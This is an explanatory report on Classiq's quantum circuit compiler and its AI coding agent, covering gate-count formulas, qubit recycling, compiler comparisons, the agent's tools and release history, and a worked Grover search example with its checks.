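In a release on 8 November 2026, Classiq gave formulas for the number of CX gates and layers needed for a gate with n controls. Without helper qubits, the gate takes 4n² − 4n + 2 CX gates and 32n − 45 layers. For 20 controls, that is 1,522 CX gates and 595 layers. With one helper qubit, it takes 6n − 6 CX gates, or 114 for 20 controls. If a program contained only this 20-control gate and the user wanted the fewest CX gates, raising the width limit from 21 to 22 qubits would cut the count by a factor of 13. At an error rate of 0.05 percent per CX gate, the chance that all the CX gates work would rise from about 47 percent to 94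 percent.

The circuits with helpers come from Khattar and Gidney's *Rise of conditionally clean ancillae for efficient quantum circuit constructions* (2024). One helper is enough because the controls can serve as the others. The circuit first records in the helper whether two controls are both 1. Only the cases where they are still matter, and in those cases their values are known, so later steps can borrow them. With two helpers, the depth grows with the logarithm of the number of controls, so doubling the controls adds a roughly fixed number of layers.

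Before this release, the same gate without helpers took 2,820 CX gates and 6,076 layers. The narrowest circuit a user could get in October was about ten times as deep as the one available in November. The engine's circuits can be only as good as the implementations in its library, and this improvement came from a decomposition that da Silva and Park published in 2022.

Addition shows the same pattern. In a larger example, Goldfriend and colleagues encoded a matrix with about a million rows in a circuit that needs several additions. With a limit of 45 qubits, the engine used an adder based on the quantum Fourier transform, which needs no helper qubits, and the circuit had 44 qubits and 1,480 CX gates. With a limit of 90, it switched to a ripple-carry adder, which carries from digit to digit as people do on paper. That circuit had three more qubits, for a total of 47, but 43 percent fewer CX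 gates, for a total of 842.

The choice is sometimes less stark now. On 22 November 2026, Classiq adopted a ripple-carry adder from *Quantum Addition Circuits and Unbounded Fan-Out* (2009) that needs no helpers. It replaces the Fourier adder in most cases where a program adds one quantum variable to another without helpers, and Classiq reports that it uses far fewer CX gates and has less depth. The matrix example adds constants, and Classiq had introduced another intermediate option for that a week earlier.

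### Recycling helpers in large programs

In a large program, the order of the calls determines how many helper qubits are free at any moment. *Scalable Memory Recycling for Large Quantum Programs* (2025), which Classiq lists among its technical papers, describes a method that represents the program as a graph in which some steps take qubits, some release them, and others borrow helpers and return them. The method then looks for an order in which qubits become free before other steps need them. For example, a loop may use and clean up a helper ten times. It needs one helper if each pass finishes before the next begins, but ten if every pass takes its helper at the start.

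The method also needs a rule for which released qubits a step can reuse. Under a cautious rule, a step can reuse a qubit only if that step already had to wait for the one that released the qubit. This rarely makes the circuit deeper, but it prevents functions that don't depend on each other from sharing qubits.

A more permissive rule allows any reuse that leaves the depth unchanged. Suppose a function will finish at layer 500 in any case and needs a helper qubit for its last 200 layers, so the helper must be free by layer 300. If the available qubits become free at layers 120, 280 and 350, the compiler picks the one from layer 280 and saves the one from layer 120 for a function that starts sooner. These checks take the compiler longer because it has to look at the gates inside each function.

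Finding a good order for the N steps in the graph takes time proportional to N². Splitting the graph into P groups, sorting each group and then sorting the groups reduces this to about N²/P + P². For 1,000 steps, using 100 groups of ten cuts the work from 1,000,000 units to 20,000. With the best number of groups, the time grows as N^(4/3).

Grouping can also prevent some qubit reuse. If steps A and B are in one group and C has to come after A, the whole group goes before C, so B can't reuse a qubit that C releases. The paper suggests using the program's functions as groups, which is an advantage of compiling from a high-level language.

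The paper reports no test programs and no measured savings in qubits, depth or compilation time, although it says that grouping even a few functions can "dramatically improve" compilation time. The scaling argument is sound, but users can't estimate from it how many qubits they would save.

*SQUARE* (2020), an earlier system for reusing helper qubits, weighed the extra gates needed for uncomputation against the qubits saved. In September 2026, Classiq made its compiler release helpers earlier when the objective is width. Classiq warns that the program may then have to recompute values it had already uncomputed, which can increase depth and the number of two-qubit gates.

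Other researchers have also automated much of this. *ReOC* (2026) credits Unqomp, the method behind Qrisp's cleanup, as the first procedure to add uncomputation to a given circuit automatically. Its successor, Reqomp, uses more gates to reduce the number of helpers. Goldfriend and colleagues claim novelty more narrowly, for an engine that decides on reuse and on each function's implementation in the same search.

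### Fitting the circuit to a device

Transpilation then rewrites the circuit to use only gates that a particular machine has, and to apply two-qubit gates only to pairs of qubits that the machine connects. Some machines can apply a gate to any two qubits, but many connect each qubit only to its neighbors. On those machines, the compiler has to move values between qubits with SWAP gates, each of which normally takes three CX gates.

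Classiq's *Hardware-Aware Synthesis* gives the example of six qubits in a 2-by-3 grid. If a program needs a CX gate between opposite corners, two SWAPs can bring the values next to each other, so one CX gate becomes seven. A good initial placement of the variables avoids some of these moves.

The connections between a device's qubits can change which implementation is best. An extra CX gate adds little overhead on a fully connected machine but may need several SWAPs on a sparsely connected one. Goldfriend and colleagues therefore argue that a compiler should account for the device while choosing implementations. An ordinary transpiler starts from a finished list of gates, so it can't switch to a different adder.

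Since July 2026, Classiq's compiler has left transpilation, the translation of a program for a device, until after synthesis. Classiq's *Quantum Program Transpilation* explains that synthesis now returns a program with all its implementations and qubits settled. Transpilation happens when the user exports the program, asks for its hardware metrics or runs it. Classiq's *Recap July 2026* (2026) reports that the new architecture makes synthesis up to ten times faster. Neither page explains how far the connections between a device's qubits still influence the choice of implementations. The memory-recycling method ignores these connections, so it may reuse a qubit that is far from where the program needs it.

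The change also means that one function reports a program's width, depth and gate counts before transpilation and another reports them afterwards. Only the figures from after transpilation describe a circuit for actual hardware, and a comparison between compilers has to use the same kind of figures for both.

A user who keeps Classiq's default settings gets less optimization than the software can provide. When a user runs a program, Classiq ignores the transpilation level chosen during synthesis. It only breaks the program down into the device's gates unless the user requests heavier optimization passes. In July 2025, the company also lowered the default synthesis effort from 3, the highest level, to 1.

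### Comparisons with other compilers

Goldfriend and colleagues compared Classiq 0.60.0 with Qiskit 1.2.4, PennyLane 0.39.0 and TKET 1.34.0, a compiler from the hardware maker Quantinuum. They ran all the tools on the same computer and stopped when compilation took around 1,000 seconds. They then reduced every circuit to CX and single-qubit gates and counted the CX gates.

Their first test was a quantum walk, in which a "coin" qubit determines whether a walker moves forward or back on a circle of 2^N positions. Each move adds or subtracts 1, which the researchers wrote as a series of many-controlled X gates. With enough helper qubits, the number of CX gates grew as N² in Classiq's circuits, as N³ in TKET's, and faster still in Qiskit's and PennyLane's. Doubling N would multiply Classiq's count by about four and TKET's by about eight.

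The paper also shows two of Classiq's own circuits for a small walk on a circle, one with 5 qubits and 274 CX gates and the other with 7 qubits and 120 CX gates. The paper says the circle has 32 positions, but that would require six qubits, five for the position and one for the coin. A five-qubit circuit fits a circle of 16 positions.

The other test applied a degree-3 polynomial to a matrix, using a method that underlies quantum algorithms for solving linear equations. Classiq again needed fewer CX gates. According to the paper's summary, the approach reduces resources "by orders of magnitude" compared with existing ones.

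The choice of rival programs explains part of the gap. Goldfriend and colleagues acknowledge that the other toolkits had more efficient many-controlled gates that use helper qubits, but they left these out because the rival compilers would have given every gate its own helpers, making the circuit very wide. A programmer could have passed the same helpers to each gate by hand. The researchers call this impractical, which is fair for a large, irregular program but less so for a series of similar gates. They also suspect that Qiskit and PennyLane did worst because both handled one nested control inefficiently, a flaw that later versions could fix.

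Qiskit has improved since then. By March 2025, *Scalable Memory Recycling for Large Quantum Programs* described it as already having limited support for reusing qubits, mainly for many-controlled gates, which are the gates in the walk test. *When Equivalent Quantum Circuits Lose Synthesis Choices* (2026) studies Qiskit 2.5.2, which identifies unused qubits that can serve as clean helpers. Classiq has also improved its many-controlled gate, so the 2024 results are a poor guide to the gap today.

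*How Compact Can Quantum Circuits Get?*, from the Japanese technology company SoftBank, appears to be the only outside comparison that includes Classiq. The researchers used Qiskit, TKET and Qmod to estimate the lowest energy of chains of two, three and four hydrogen atoms. Their algorithm, quantum phase estimation, gives the energy in binary, using one helper qubit per digit. They compiled circuits with two to six helper qubits, then ran the TKET and Qmod versions on Reimei, a 20-qubit Quantinuum machine.

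TKET and Qmod both produced more compact circuits than Qiskit, and Qmod did best when the researchers used a "flexible" arrangement for the repeated parts of the algorithm. Reimei's error rate was 0.141 percent per two-qubit gate, so SoftBank put the practical limit at around 700 such gates. A circuit with that many would get through all of them without an error only about 37 percent of the time. For two hydrogen atoms and six helper qubits, Qmod's circuit stayed under the limit and TKET's did not. The energy estimate from TKET's circuit was also much worse.

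This is better evidence than Classiq's own tests because it connects a smaller circuit to a better answer on real hardware. But the results mention the flexible arrangement only for Qmod, so some of the advantage may come from how the researchers wrote the program. SoftBank is also not neutral, since Classiq's *Press Releases* list a strategic investment by SoftBank Vision Fund 2. The line counts by Corrales-Garro and colleagues may not be independent either, because their paper appears on a Classiq page of work by the company and "collaborating researchers".

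Other recent comparisons leave Classiq out. IBM's *Qiskit performance* covers Braket, BQSKit, Cirq, Qiskit, Staq and TKET. In an IBM presentation, Nation (2025) reports that one circuit of multi-controlled gates took 2,725 two-qubit gates in Qiskit, 4,457 in TKET and 17,414 in Cirq. Qiskit does better than TKET in IBM's example but worse in Classiq's and SoftBank's. Rankings evidently depend a lot on the task, the software version and who sets up the test.

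*Circuit compilation in the quspect quantum SDK* (2026) tests the newer quspect compiler against Qiskit, TKET and QMAP. The compiler prioritizes reducing the number of two-qubit gates, which sometimes makes its circuits deeper. For a Fourier transform on 50 fully connected qubits, its circuit has a depth of 980, compared with 632 for Qiskit, a difference that gate counts alone would not show.

### Why the best circuit isn't guaranteed

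No practical compiler can promise the best possible circuit for every program. *(A Variant of) Clifford Circuit Synthesis is NP-Complete* (2026) proves that a version of the problem is NP-complete even for Clifford circuits, which use a restricted set of gates and which ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. Roughly, this means that no known method solves every case in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size.

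Classiq's engine has an easier task because it chooses among listed implementations instead of all possible circuits, but it can still miss the best combination. If the goal is to minimize CX gates, for example, it may keep only the implementation of each function that uses the fewest before the search begins. Goldfriend and colleagues say this could exclude the best solution, but that they haven't seen it happen. When a large function depends on an earlier one, the engine also delays every part of the large function, including parts that could have started sooner. It adds up gate counts without checking whether neighboring gates cancel, and it may split a big program into smaller problems that it solves separately.

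The user can limit how long the search runs. According to Classiq's *Synthesis Preferences*, a low effort level may fail to meet a constraint that a higher level could satisfy, but a higher level doesn't guarantee a better result.

A longer search wouldn't fix a poor choice of algorithm. In the quantum-walk test, the engine could choose how to build each many-controlled gate, but it couldn't replace the whole series with an adder. In August 2026, Classiq gave the statement `x += 1` its own set of implementations, but these may not help a programmer who writes out the series of gates instead.

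The algorithm also determines how fast the circuit grows. In the basic form of phase estimation, each extra binary digit of precision doubles the number of times the circuit repeats its main operation. A compiler that halves the size of that operation therefore allows about one more digit in a circuit of the same size. For the chains of three and four hydrogen atoms, SoftBank's circuits exceeded 700 two-qubit gates with both TKET and Qmod, and the energy estimates from both were unstable.

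## How the agent works and what users can get

The agent's main job is to write the Qmod model that the synthesis engine needs as input. It is a general language model given written instructions, current reference pages, a library of quantum code and access to the compiler. Classiq's documentation doesn't mention training a language model on quantum code, although the company's April release called the agent a "trained development partner". The agent reads what it needs to know about Qmod as it works, beyond what the language model learned in its general training.

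### Skills, reference pages and the Library

These parts are easiest to see in the Quantum Engineer plugin, because the user adds them to a coding agent that already has its own language model. The plugin is a folder with Classiq's skills and the settings for an MCP server. It also needs the `classiq` Python package, which connects to the company's compiler.

Classiq lists seven skills for quantum work, and the coding agent picks the one that fits each part of a request. The table shows how the work divides in each phase.

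| Phase | Skill | What the language model does | What other software does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the model | Modeling (Python) or Native Qmod | Chooses an algorithm and writes the program | Nothing yet |
| Compiling | Synthesis | Sets the objective and any width limit | The synthesis engine builds the circuit |
| Inspecting the circuit | Analyzer | Judges whether the circuit suits the machine | Classiq's software counts qubits, layers and gates |
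| Running | Execution | Chooses the backend and the kind of run | The simulator or quantum computer runs the circuit |
| Reading the results | Post-processing | Explains the results and may write code to process them | Python carries out any calculations |
| Moving from Qiskit | Qiskit migration | Rewrites a Qiskit program as a Qmod model | The synthesis engine compiles the new version |

Another skill installs the Python package and helps the user log in. Classiq's documentation describes what the skills cover but doesn't include their text, so outsiders can't judge how much expertise they contain.

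The MCP server, `classiq-mcp`, gives the agent access to current documentation. To test the connection, Classiq suggests asking the agent to look up `synthesize` and checking that it calls the server. The software company Qt offers a similar server for its application framework. Qt's *MCP Tools* explains that a language model connected to a server can fetch the authoritative answer instead of having to guess from its training data. The agent then uses the returned text to inform its next step.

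The Classiq Library supplies working code. In a blog post of 9 July 2026, Classiq (2026) described the library as open-source and tested, with material in 14 categories of algorithms and 12 fields. The agent can call a library function, such as one for phase estimation, which the engine then turns into gates. It can also read a complete example and adapt it. Classiq's *Release News* (2026) lists a new example that calculates the energy of a water molecule, using a quantum method for a small, chemically active fragment and a less computationally demanding conventional method for the rest. An agent asked to do the same for another molecule would have much less to work out from scratch.

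The July post also calls the Library's components "validated", a narrower claim than Classiq made in April, when it said the agent's own programs were "fully validated".

### What happens to a request

Suppose the user in the earlier example, who asked to add two integers, also wants to use as few qubits as possible. The language model follows the modeling instructions, looks up any syntax it needs and writes the lines that end in `z |= x + y`. To keep the number of qubits low, it sets width as the objective. The coding agent then runs the program, which sends the quantum model to Classiq's engine.

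The engine works out how many qubits `y` and `z` need, picks an adder and assigns the qubits. A simulator runs the circuit and returns the counts, which the language model explains to the user.

In this example, the language model never handles the adder's gates, but its choices can still have a large effect on a circuit. Grover's search, for instance, repeats one operation several times, and the number of repetitions affects both the circuit's depth and the chance of a right answer. The language model chooses that number, and the engine builds as many repetitions as the program specifies. Classiq's guide to its web interface suggests asking the agent, "Why did you choose 2 Grover iterations?"

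The web interface divides the work in the same way, but its agent has separate tools for compiling and running programs. With the plugin, the Python program itself calls `synthesize`. In the web interface, a program that did this used to fail, sometimes with an authentication error. Classiq (2026) reports in its release notes that since 15 November the agent has removed such calls and used its own tools instead.

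### From code generator to agent

Classiq offered AI help well before April 2026:

| Date | Release | What it did | Who could use it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | Classiq Quantum AI | Turned prompts and scanned papers into code | Not stated |
| 8 September 2025 | Agent in Classiq Studio | Helped users write programs in the browser | Studio users with their own API key |
| 2 February 2026 | Classiq 1.0 | Combined the Studio assistant with a starting prompt for other agents | Platform users |
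| 23 April 2026 | Classiq Quantum Agent | Promised help with whole projects | Not stated |
| 9 July 2026 | Quantum Engineer plugin | Added Classiq's tools to general coding agents | Enterprise and early-adopter customers |
| 9 July 2026 | Classiq Assistant (beta) | Wrote and compiled models on the web platform | Subscribers |
| 6 September 2026 | Quantum Engineering interface (beta) | Added running and analysis on the web platform | Subscribers |

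An investor's page, *Classiq INTRODUCED CLASSIQ QUANTUM AI, a natural-language-driven code generator for AI computing*, describes the first of these products. That product's main advertised feature, turning a research paper into code, is also one of the example requests for the latest interface. The biggest change is in how much the software does after writing the code.

In September 2025, Classiq added Cline, a general coding agent, to its browser-based programming environment, Classiq Studio. Users had to supply an API key, a code that gives software access to a language model through the user's account with its provider. For people who worked on their own computers, Classiq published a starting prompt to paste into a coding agent. It begins, "You are a quantum algorithms expert specializing in the Classiq python SDK." (The SDK is the Python package.)

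The rest of the prompt tells the agent to use high-level constructs instead of individual gates, and to write Python unless the user asks for Qmod's own syntax. It refers the agent to five folders in the Library, which hold algorithms, applications, tutorials, reusable functions and a language reference. The agent should also include a clear problem statement and comments, and pay attention to the circuit's size. The prompt doesn't tell the agent to compile the program, run it or compare the result with a known answer. The plugin's skills improve on the prompt most clearly by covering how to compile and run programs and interpret the results.

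Classiq 1.0 made few changes to the AI features. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Classiq 1.0 Delivers Production-Ready Framework for Quantum Engineering* (2026) reported that the new version integrated "AI-driven guidance". Classiq's *Releases* (2026) shows that this guidance consisted of the assistant in Studio and the starting prompt, both of which already existed.

It isn't clear who pays for the language model in Studio. In December 2025, Classiq announced a built-in integration that needed no outside API tokens, but in an undated guide to the Studio agent, it tells users to enter a key from their preferred provider. Studio may offer both, or the guide may be out of date. According to the guide, the agent can also run programs on the simulator and read the results.

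Classiq seems to have announced the new agent in April, before most customers could get it. The release notes for 23 April list only a bug fix for models saved with older versions. The next AI feature in the notes, dated 17 May, is support for GitHub Copilot in Studio. In July, Classiq wrote that it had "introduced" the agents in April and was now putting them where customers already worked. Some customers may have had them earlier, since the same post mentions early-adopter accounts.

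The plugin and the Assistant followed on 9 July. Classiq's blog post and release notes both give that date, although a monthly recap lists them among the company's June releases.

The plugin covered the whole process, from writing a model to interpreting the results, and Classiq recommended it for research, multi-step projects and reproducing papers. The Assistant only wrote and compiled models. It could predict what a program's results should look like, but users had to choose a backend, run the program and interpret the measurements themselves. They also had to set any optimization goals or hardware limits elsewhere on the platform.

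In its guide to the Assistant, Classiq warned that requests for parameterized circuits, complex Hamiltonian simulation or rarely used library functions might produce incomplete or incorrect programs. A parameterized circuit has adjustable angles, which an ordinary computer tunes between runs. Hamiltonian simulation calculates how a physical system, such as a molecule, changes over time. Both are common in quantum chemistry, so the Assistant was weak in methods that matter for pharmaceuticals, the first field named in the April release.

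Classiq advised users to begin with a simple request, because too many technical details at the start made failure more likely. If synthesis failed, the Assistant retried automatically. It could handle only one request at a time, and users had to save the generated model themselves.

### What users can get now

The Quantum Engineering interface comes closest to the April description. Classiq's guide to it is undated, but the release notes list a "New Agentic Platform Interface" on 6 September 2026, which opens from the same home-page banner. In its current overview, Classiq presents this interface as the way to use agents on its website and the plugin as the way to use them elsewhere. The overview no longer mentions the Assistant.

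The user types a goal or uploads a paper, a circuit diagram or a code file. The agent replies with a plan and works through it. It produces a Qmod program, a circuit, a chart of the measurement results and a report. The user can open and revise each of these, and can expand each tool call to see what the agent ran.

One of the guide's example requests is to split six nodes in a ring into two groups so that as many links as possible connect the two groups. The best answer is easy to find by hand, because alternating the groups around the ring makes all six links connect them. A task like this tests the agent but doesn't show any benefit from quantum computing.

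Classiq has filled several gaps since September:

- Since 27 September, the agent has been able to ask for a hardware provider's credentials and run a job under the user's account if it can't run through Classiq's.
- Since 25 October, it has been able to read the metrics that Classiq's software computes for a circuit, so it can report exact depth and gate counts and compare versions.
- Since 8 November, it has been able to write and run programs that alternate between an ordinary computer and a quantum circuit. The release also made the interface give reasons for failed steps.
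- Since 22 November, it has been able to run such a program written by the user, and to cancel a job.

The October change matters because Classiq said in its April release that the agent could optimize circuits under real-world constraints. To reduce a circuit's depth over several attempts, an agent needs the depth after each one. For the interface's first seven weeks, users could see those figures but the agent couldn't access them.

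The November programs run only on Classiq's simulator, with at most 24 qubits. At 24 qubits, the simulator tracks about 17 million amplitudes, which an ordinary computer can handle. For standard minimization problems, the agent uses a separate built-in method.

The interface is still in beta. In its guide, Classiq tells users to treat the output as a draft, review the code and check results against known cases where they can. It warns that output may be incomplete or incorrect for large or novel problems. But its product page promises "outputs you can trust rather than outputs you have to verify from scratch". The guide's advice is safer to follow, especially since people are most likely to want expert help with large or novel problems.

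The interface requires an active subscription, and Classiq now restricts the plugin to enterprise customers. On 9 August 2026, Classiq made the platform invitation-only and stopped offering free access, although existing users kept theirs. Enterprise customers may also need their administrators' help to install the plugin. For example, the enterprise version of Cursor disables local plugins by default.

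People without an account can still download the Library and give it to a coding agent along with the 2025 starting prompt. The agent could then write Qmod programs, but it would need access to Classiq's engine to compile them.

### Is context the advantage?

Classiq wrote in July that its advantage was the context it provides, and that "the model isn't the advantage" because any tool can call a language model. By context it meant Qmod, the Library and its specialists' continuing tests of the agents. It hasn't published the results of those tests.

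Classiq argues that language models are good at expressing what a program should do but less suited to numbering qubits, cleaning up helper qubits and deciding when to reuse them. With Qmod, the language model can describe the intended calculation, and the engine handles those details.

The earlier example of adding two numbers makes this argument plausible, because the Qmod version doesn't require numbering qubits or ordering carries as the Qiskit program does. Qmod's advantage is smaller when Qiskit has a ready-made function for the task, because a language model can call that function. In either language, the model still has to choose a suitable algorithm and turn the user's problem into numbers and conditions.

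Classiq's greater difficulty is that language models have had far less Qmod than Qiskit to learn from. Classiq announced Qmod only in 2024, and the main public collection of Qmod code is the company's own Library. Qiskit has a much larger body of public code, and IBM's *Qiskit Code Assistant* describes training an assistant on millions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Qiskit toolkit, along with years of code examples. By Classiq's argument about scarce training data, a language model without extra help should do worse in Qmod than in Qiskit.

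Frequent changes to Qmod add to the problem. In early August 2025, a programmer could write:

```python
phase(expr=x**2, theta=pi/4)
```

Later that month, Classiq renamed `expr` to `phase_expr`, and in April 2026 it renamed `theta` to `coefficient`. A language model that had learned the older line would get both names wrong. In November 2026, Classiq changed a function that adds a constant so that it takes a list of binary digits instead of an integer. To add 6, a program must now supply `[False, True, True]`, lowest digit first. A language model trained before the change couldn't have learned the new format.

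The skills, the MCP server and the Library are meant to make up for what training didn't provide. *El Agente Cuántico* (2025) offers outside evidence that this approach can work. It describes a multi-agent system that turns plain-language requests into quantum simulations. The system works with several quantum software packages by reading their documentation and programming interfaces, and its tasks include error correction and estimating the resources a calculation needs.

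That result supports Classiq's approach but weakens its claim to a special advantage, because other companies can also give language models good documentation. Reference pages are also more useful for correcting a function's name than for combining functions in a new algorithm. An agent would probably find few examples to adapt for the weak spots Classiq lists, such as rarely used functions and novel problems.

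Classiq's lasting advantage is more likely to come from the compiler and from keeping the instructions and examples current. The Library is open to everyone, and better general language models will also help Classiq's competitors.

### The claim to be the "only" such stack

Minerbi claimed in April that Classiq had "the only stack designed to be natively understood by large language models". "Natively understood" has no standard technical meaning. If it means that language models learned the software in training, the phrase fits Qiskit better.

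If it means that the developer has adapted its software for AI agents, IBM has done the same. IBM's *Qiskit MCP Servers* describes an open-source set of servers through which agents can search Qiskit's documentation, build and optimize circuits, and run them on IBM's quantum computers. The basic Qiskit server and the documentation server don't require a login, but the server for IBM's code assistant requires a premium plan.

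TensorCircuit-NG, another quantum programming toolkit, also claims to be first. Its *Agentic Development* calls the toolkit "the world's first AI-native quantum programming platform". The toolkit comes with instructions and skill files for coding agents. Its *Agentic Quantum Research* has a starting prompt that resembles Classiq's but also includes instructions for the agent to run experiments and tests.

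The IBM and TensorCircuit-NG pages are undated, so they don't show what was available when Minerbi made his claim. *El Agente Cuántico* predates his claim by about four months. Its agents ran simulations as well as writing code, which contradicts Minerbi's statement that earlier AI tools only helped write code.

Classiq could defend the narrower claim that its agent writes in a language designed to let a compiler choose the circuits. Even that wouldn't establish that Classiq is the only company to offer such an agent, and the language, Qmod, predates the agent by almost two years.

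## One request followed from prompt to result, and what a successful compile guarantees

Classiq's documentation for the Quantum Engineer plugin includes a small search problem as an example request. The user wants all pairs of 2-bit integers, x and y, where x + y is less than 4 and x × y leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. Each number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, so there are only 16 pairs, few enough to check by hand.

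Four pairs have a product with the right remainder: (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3) and (3, 2). The last two each sum to 5, which is too large, so the answers are (1, 2) and (2, 1). The user asks the agent to find them with Grover's algorithm, run the program and show which pairs become more likely.

### The generated program

The program that Classiq gives as the agent's response begins by defining the variables and the condition (comments added):

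```python
VAR_SIZE = 2                      # qubits per number

class GroverVars(QStruct):        # groups x and y under one name
    x: QNum[VAR_SIZE]
    y: QNum[VAR_SIZE]             # each can be 0, 1, 2 or 3

@qperm
def my_predicate(vars: Const[GroverVars], res: QBit) -> None:
    # flip res if the pair meets both conditions
    res ^= (vars.x + vars.y < 4) & ((vars.x * vars.y) % 4 == 2)
```

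The function `my_predicate` contains the user's two conditions in almost the same form as the request. The compiler works out how many qubits the intermediate results need. The sum can reach 6, which takes three qubits. The product can reach 9, which would take four, but only its two lowest binary digits affect the remainder. According to Classiq's *Modulo example*, the `%` operator applies its smaller size to the expression inside it, so the compiler doesn't have to compute the other digits.

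The labels `@qperm` and `Const` declare that the function is a permutation and that it changes at most the phases of `x` and `y`. The compiler checks both declarations.

The function `main` prepares the 16 pairs and applies Grover's algorithm to them:

```python
@qfunc
def main(vars: Output[GroverVars]):
    allocate(vars)                # four qubits, all 0
    hadamard_transform(vars)      # equal combination of 16 pairs
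    power(
        2,                        # two rounds of Grover's algorithm
        lambda: grover_operator(
            # mark the pairs that meet the condition
            lambda vars: phase_oracle(predicate=my_predicate, target=vars),
            # how the program prepared the starting combination
            hadamard_transform,
            vars,
        ),
    )
```

Two more lines compile the program and run it on the simulator.

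Each round starts with `phase_oracle`, which Classiq's *Grover* defines as an operation that multiplies the amplitude of every pair that meets the condition by −1 and leaves the others unchanged. This normally takes a helper qubit, which the circuit then uncomputes. The library function `grover_operator` combines this sign flip with another step that makes the matching pairs more likely.

### Why two rounds work

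After the H gates, each of the 16 pairs has an amplitude of 1/4 and so a probability of 1/16. The sign flip changes the amplitudes of (1, 2) and (2, 1) to −1/4, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The other half of the round reflects every amplitude about the average m, so an amplitude a becomes 2m − a. Fourteen amplitudes of 1/4 and two of −1/4 have an average of 3/16. Each correct pair's amplitude therefore goes from −1/4 to 5/8, and each wrong pair's drops from 1/4 to 1/8. The chance of measuring a correct pair is now 2 × (5/8)², or 0.781.

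A general formula gives the same result. If M of N items are correct, let θ be the angle for which sin θ = √(M/N). After k rounds, the chance of measuring a correct item is

sin²((2k + 1)θ)

Here sin θ = √(2/16), so θ is about 20.7 degrees. Each round adds 2θ, or 41.4 degrees, and the chance is highest when the total is close to 90 degrees.

| Rounds | Total angle | Amplitude of each correct pair | Amplitude of each wrong pair | Chance of a correct pair |
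| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20.7° | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 62.1° | 5/8 | 1/8 | 0.781 |
| 2 | 103.5° | 11/16 | −1/16 | 0.945 |
| 3 | 144.9° | 13/32 | −7/32 | 0.330 |
| 4 | 186.3° | −5/64 | −17/64 | 0.012 |

Two rounds work best in this range. Further rounds take the angle past 90 degrees and make the result worse, whereas checking more items in an ordinary search never does.

### Checking the output

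In the plugin documentation, (1, 2) has a measured probability of 0.481 and (2, 1) has 0.463. The total is 0.944, almost exactly the predicted 0.945. The next pair in the output is (2, 2), at 0.006.

Classiq's *Grover Operator*, a page in the Library's documentation, gives full counts for the same program. In 2,048 runs, (1, 2) came up 985 times and (2, 1) 949 times. The formula predicts 968 for each, with a typical deviation of about 23. It predicts 8 for each wrong pair, and the actual counts range from 4 to 13. The program and the circuit both did what the user asked.

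The example is much weaker evidence that the agent can write a new program. Apart from the compile settings and layout, the code is the same as the Library's, including the names `GroverVars` and `my_predicate`. The Library had this program in May 2026, two months before Classiq released the plugin. The probabilities in the plugin documentation also match the Library's to three decimal places, which would be unusual for two separate random runs. In May, Classiq's *Grover Operator* showed a different run, with counts of 989 and 956.

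The agent may have found the program in the Library, as Classiq intends, or Classiq's staff may have copied the example into the documentation. Either way, the request exactly matches an existing example, which a user with a new problem wouldn't have.

### Small changes that would spoil the result

Classiq doesn't show what happens if the program is slightly wrong, but we can calculate it from the formula. Changing the `2` in `power` to a `3` gives a valid program that returns a wrong pair two times out of three. A user could still identify the correct pairs after many runs, since each would come up about 17 percent of the time and each wrong pair about 5 percent. With four rounds, the correct pairs would be the two least likely of the 16.

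An agent could get the number of rounds wrong by following the documentation too literally. In a tutorial on Grover's algorithm, Classiq gives the number as roughly π√(N/M). The usual formula is a quarter of that, which gives 2.2 rounds for this problem instead of 8.9. Nine rounds would find a correct pair only 30 percent of the time, and eight rounds only 2 percent. Classiq may only mean to show how the number grows, and another formula in the same tutorial includes the factor of a quarter.

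A user can also go wrong by changing the constant `VAR_SIZE` without adjusting the number of rounds to the size of the search. If a user set it to 3 to search all pairs of numbers from 0 to 7, the program would compile, and (1, 2) and (2, 1) would still be the only answers. But with 64 pairs to search, two rounds would succeed only 60 percent of the time, while four would succeed 99.9 percent of the time.

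Choosing that number also requires knowing how many solutions there are, which the user often doesn't know. The tutorial suggests repeating the search with more rounds each time and checking each result on an ordinary computer until one is correct. An agent would be safer doing this than guessing a number.

Mistakes in the arithmetic can be harder to notice. Suppose the program kept only the two lowest binary digits of the sum. The sum 5 would become 1, so (2, 3) and (3, 2) would also pass the test. With four of the 16 pairs marked, θ is 30 degrees. Two rounds bring the total to 150 degrees, which makes all 16 pairs equally likely again, so the chance of measuring a marked pair is 0.25, the same as guessing.

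A single round would be more misleading. It would bring the total angle to exactly 90 degrees, so every run would return one of the four marked pairs. The chart would show only four equal bars, which would look cleaner than the correct program's result, but half of the answers would be wrong.

This kind of overflow is a known hazard in quantum arithmetic. PennyLane's *How to use quantum arithmetic operators* warns that sums wrap around by default and that too few qubits can cause errors. In Qmod, the expression `vars.x + vars.y` gets as many qubits as it needs, but an in-place update such as `x += y` can wrap around, as Classiq's *Quantum Numbers and Arithmetics* explains.

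Classiq's compiler would catch one version of this mistake. If the agent wrote `vars.x += vars.y` inside `my_predicate`, the compiler would reject the program for breaking the rule against changing `x`. But the agent could also misread "2-bit integers" to mean that the sum has two bits, and write `(vars.x + vars.y) % 4 < 4`. This condition is always true, but it breaks none of the compiler's rules.

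The 2024 version of the Library's own example, Classiq's *Grover Operator*, could not have revealed such an error. It searched for pairs with a sum below 9. Two 2-bit numbers add up to at most 6, so every pair qualified, and a program that dropped the sum's highest digit would have given the same output. The current limit of 4 makes a better test.

### What "validated" and "correct" can mean

A user who receives a program from the agent has four separate things to worry about:

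| Question | How the Grover program could fail | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the code compile? | It uses an outdated function name, or changes `x` inside the condition | The compiler |
| Does the circuit match the model? | The compiler has a bug | Simulating the circuit, or testing the compiler |
| Does the model match the request? | It drops a digit of the sum or uses too many rounds | Comparing the output with known answers |
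| Is the answer worth having? | An ordinary computer can find it faster | Comparing the cost with that of the best ordinary method |

Classiq's automatic checks cover the code itself. For example, the compiler rejects a program with the wrong kinds of inputs or with a number whose size it can't work out. It also enforces the rules on helper qubits, and Classiq bases its claims about correctness mainly on these rules.

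Classiq's February 2026 press release for version 1.0 of its platform lists "correct-by-construction enforcement" as a key feature (Classiq, 2026). It describes the feature more narrowly than the name suggests, saying that the compiler cleans up local variables automatically and treats violations as errors that the programmer has to fix. In a blog post about version 1.0, Classiq (2026) says this removes "an entire class of subtle bugs".

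The checks are older than version 1.0. Classiq introduced them as warnings on 3 November 2025 and made them errors on 21 December.

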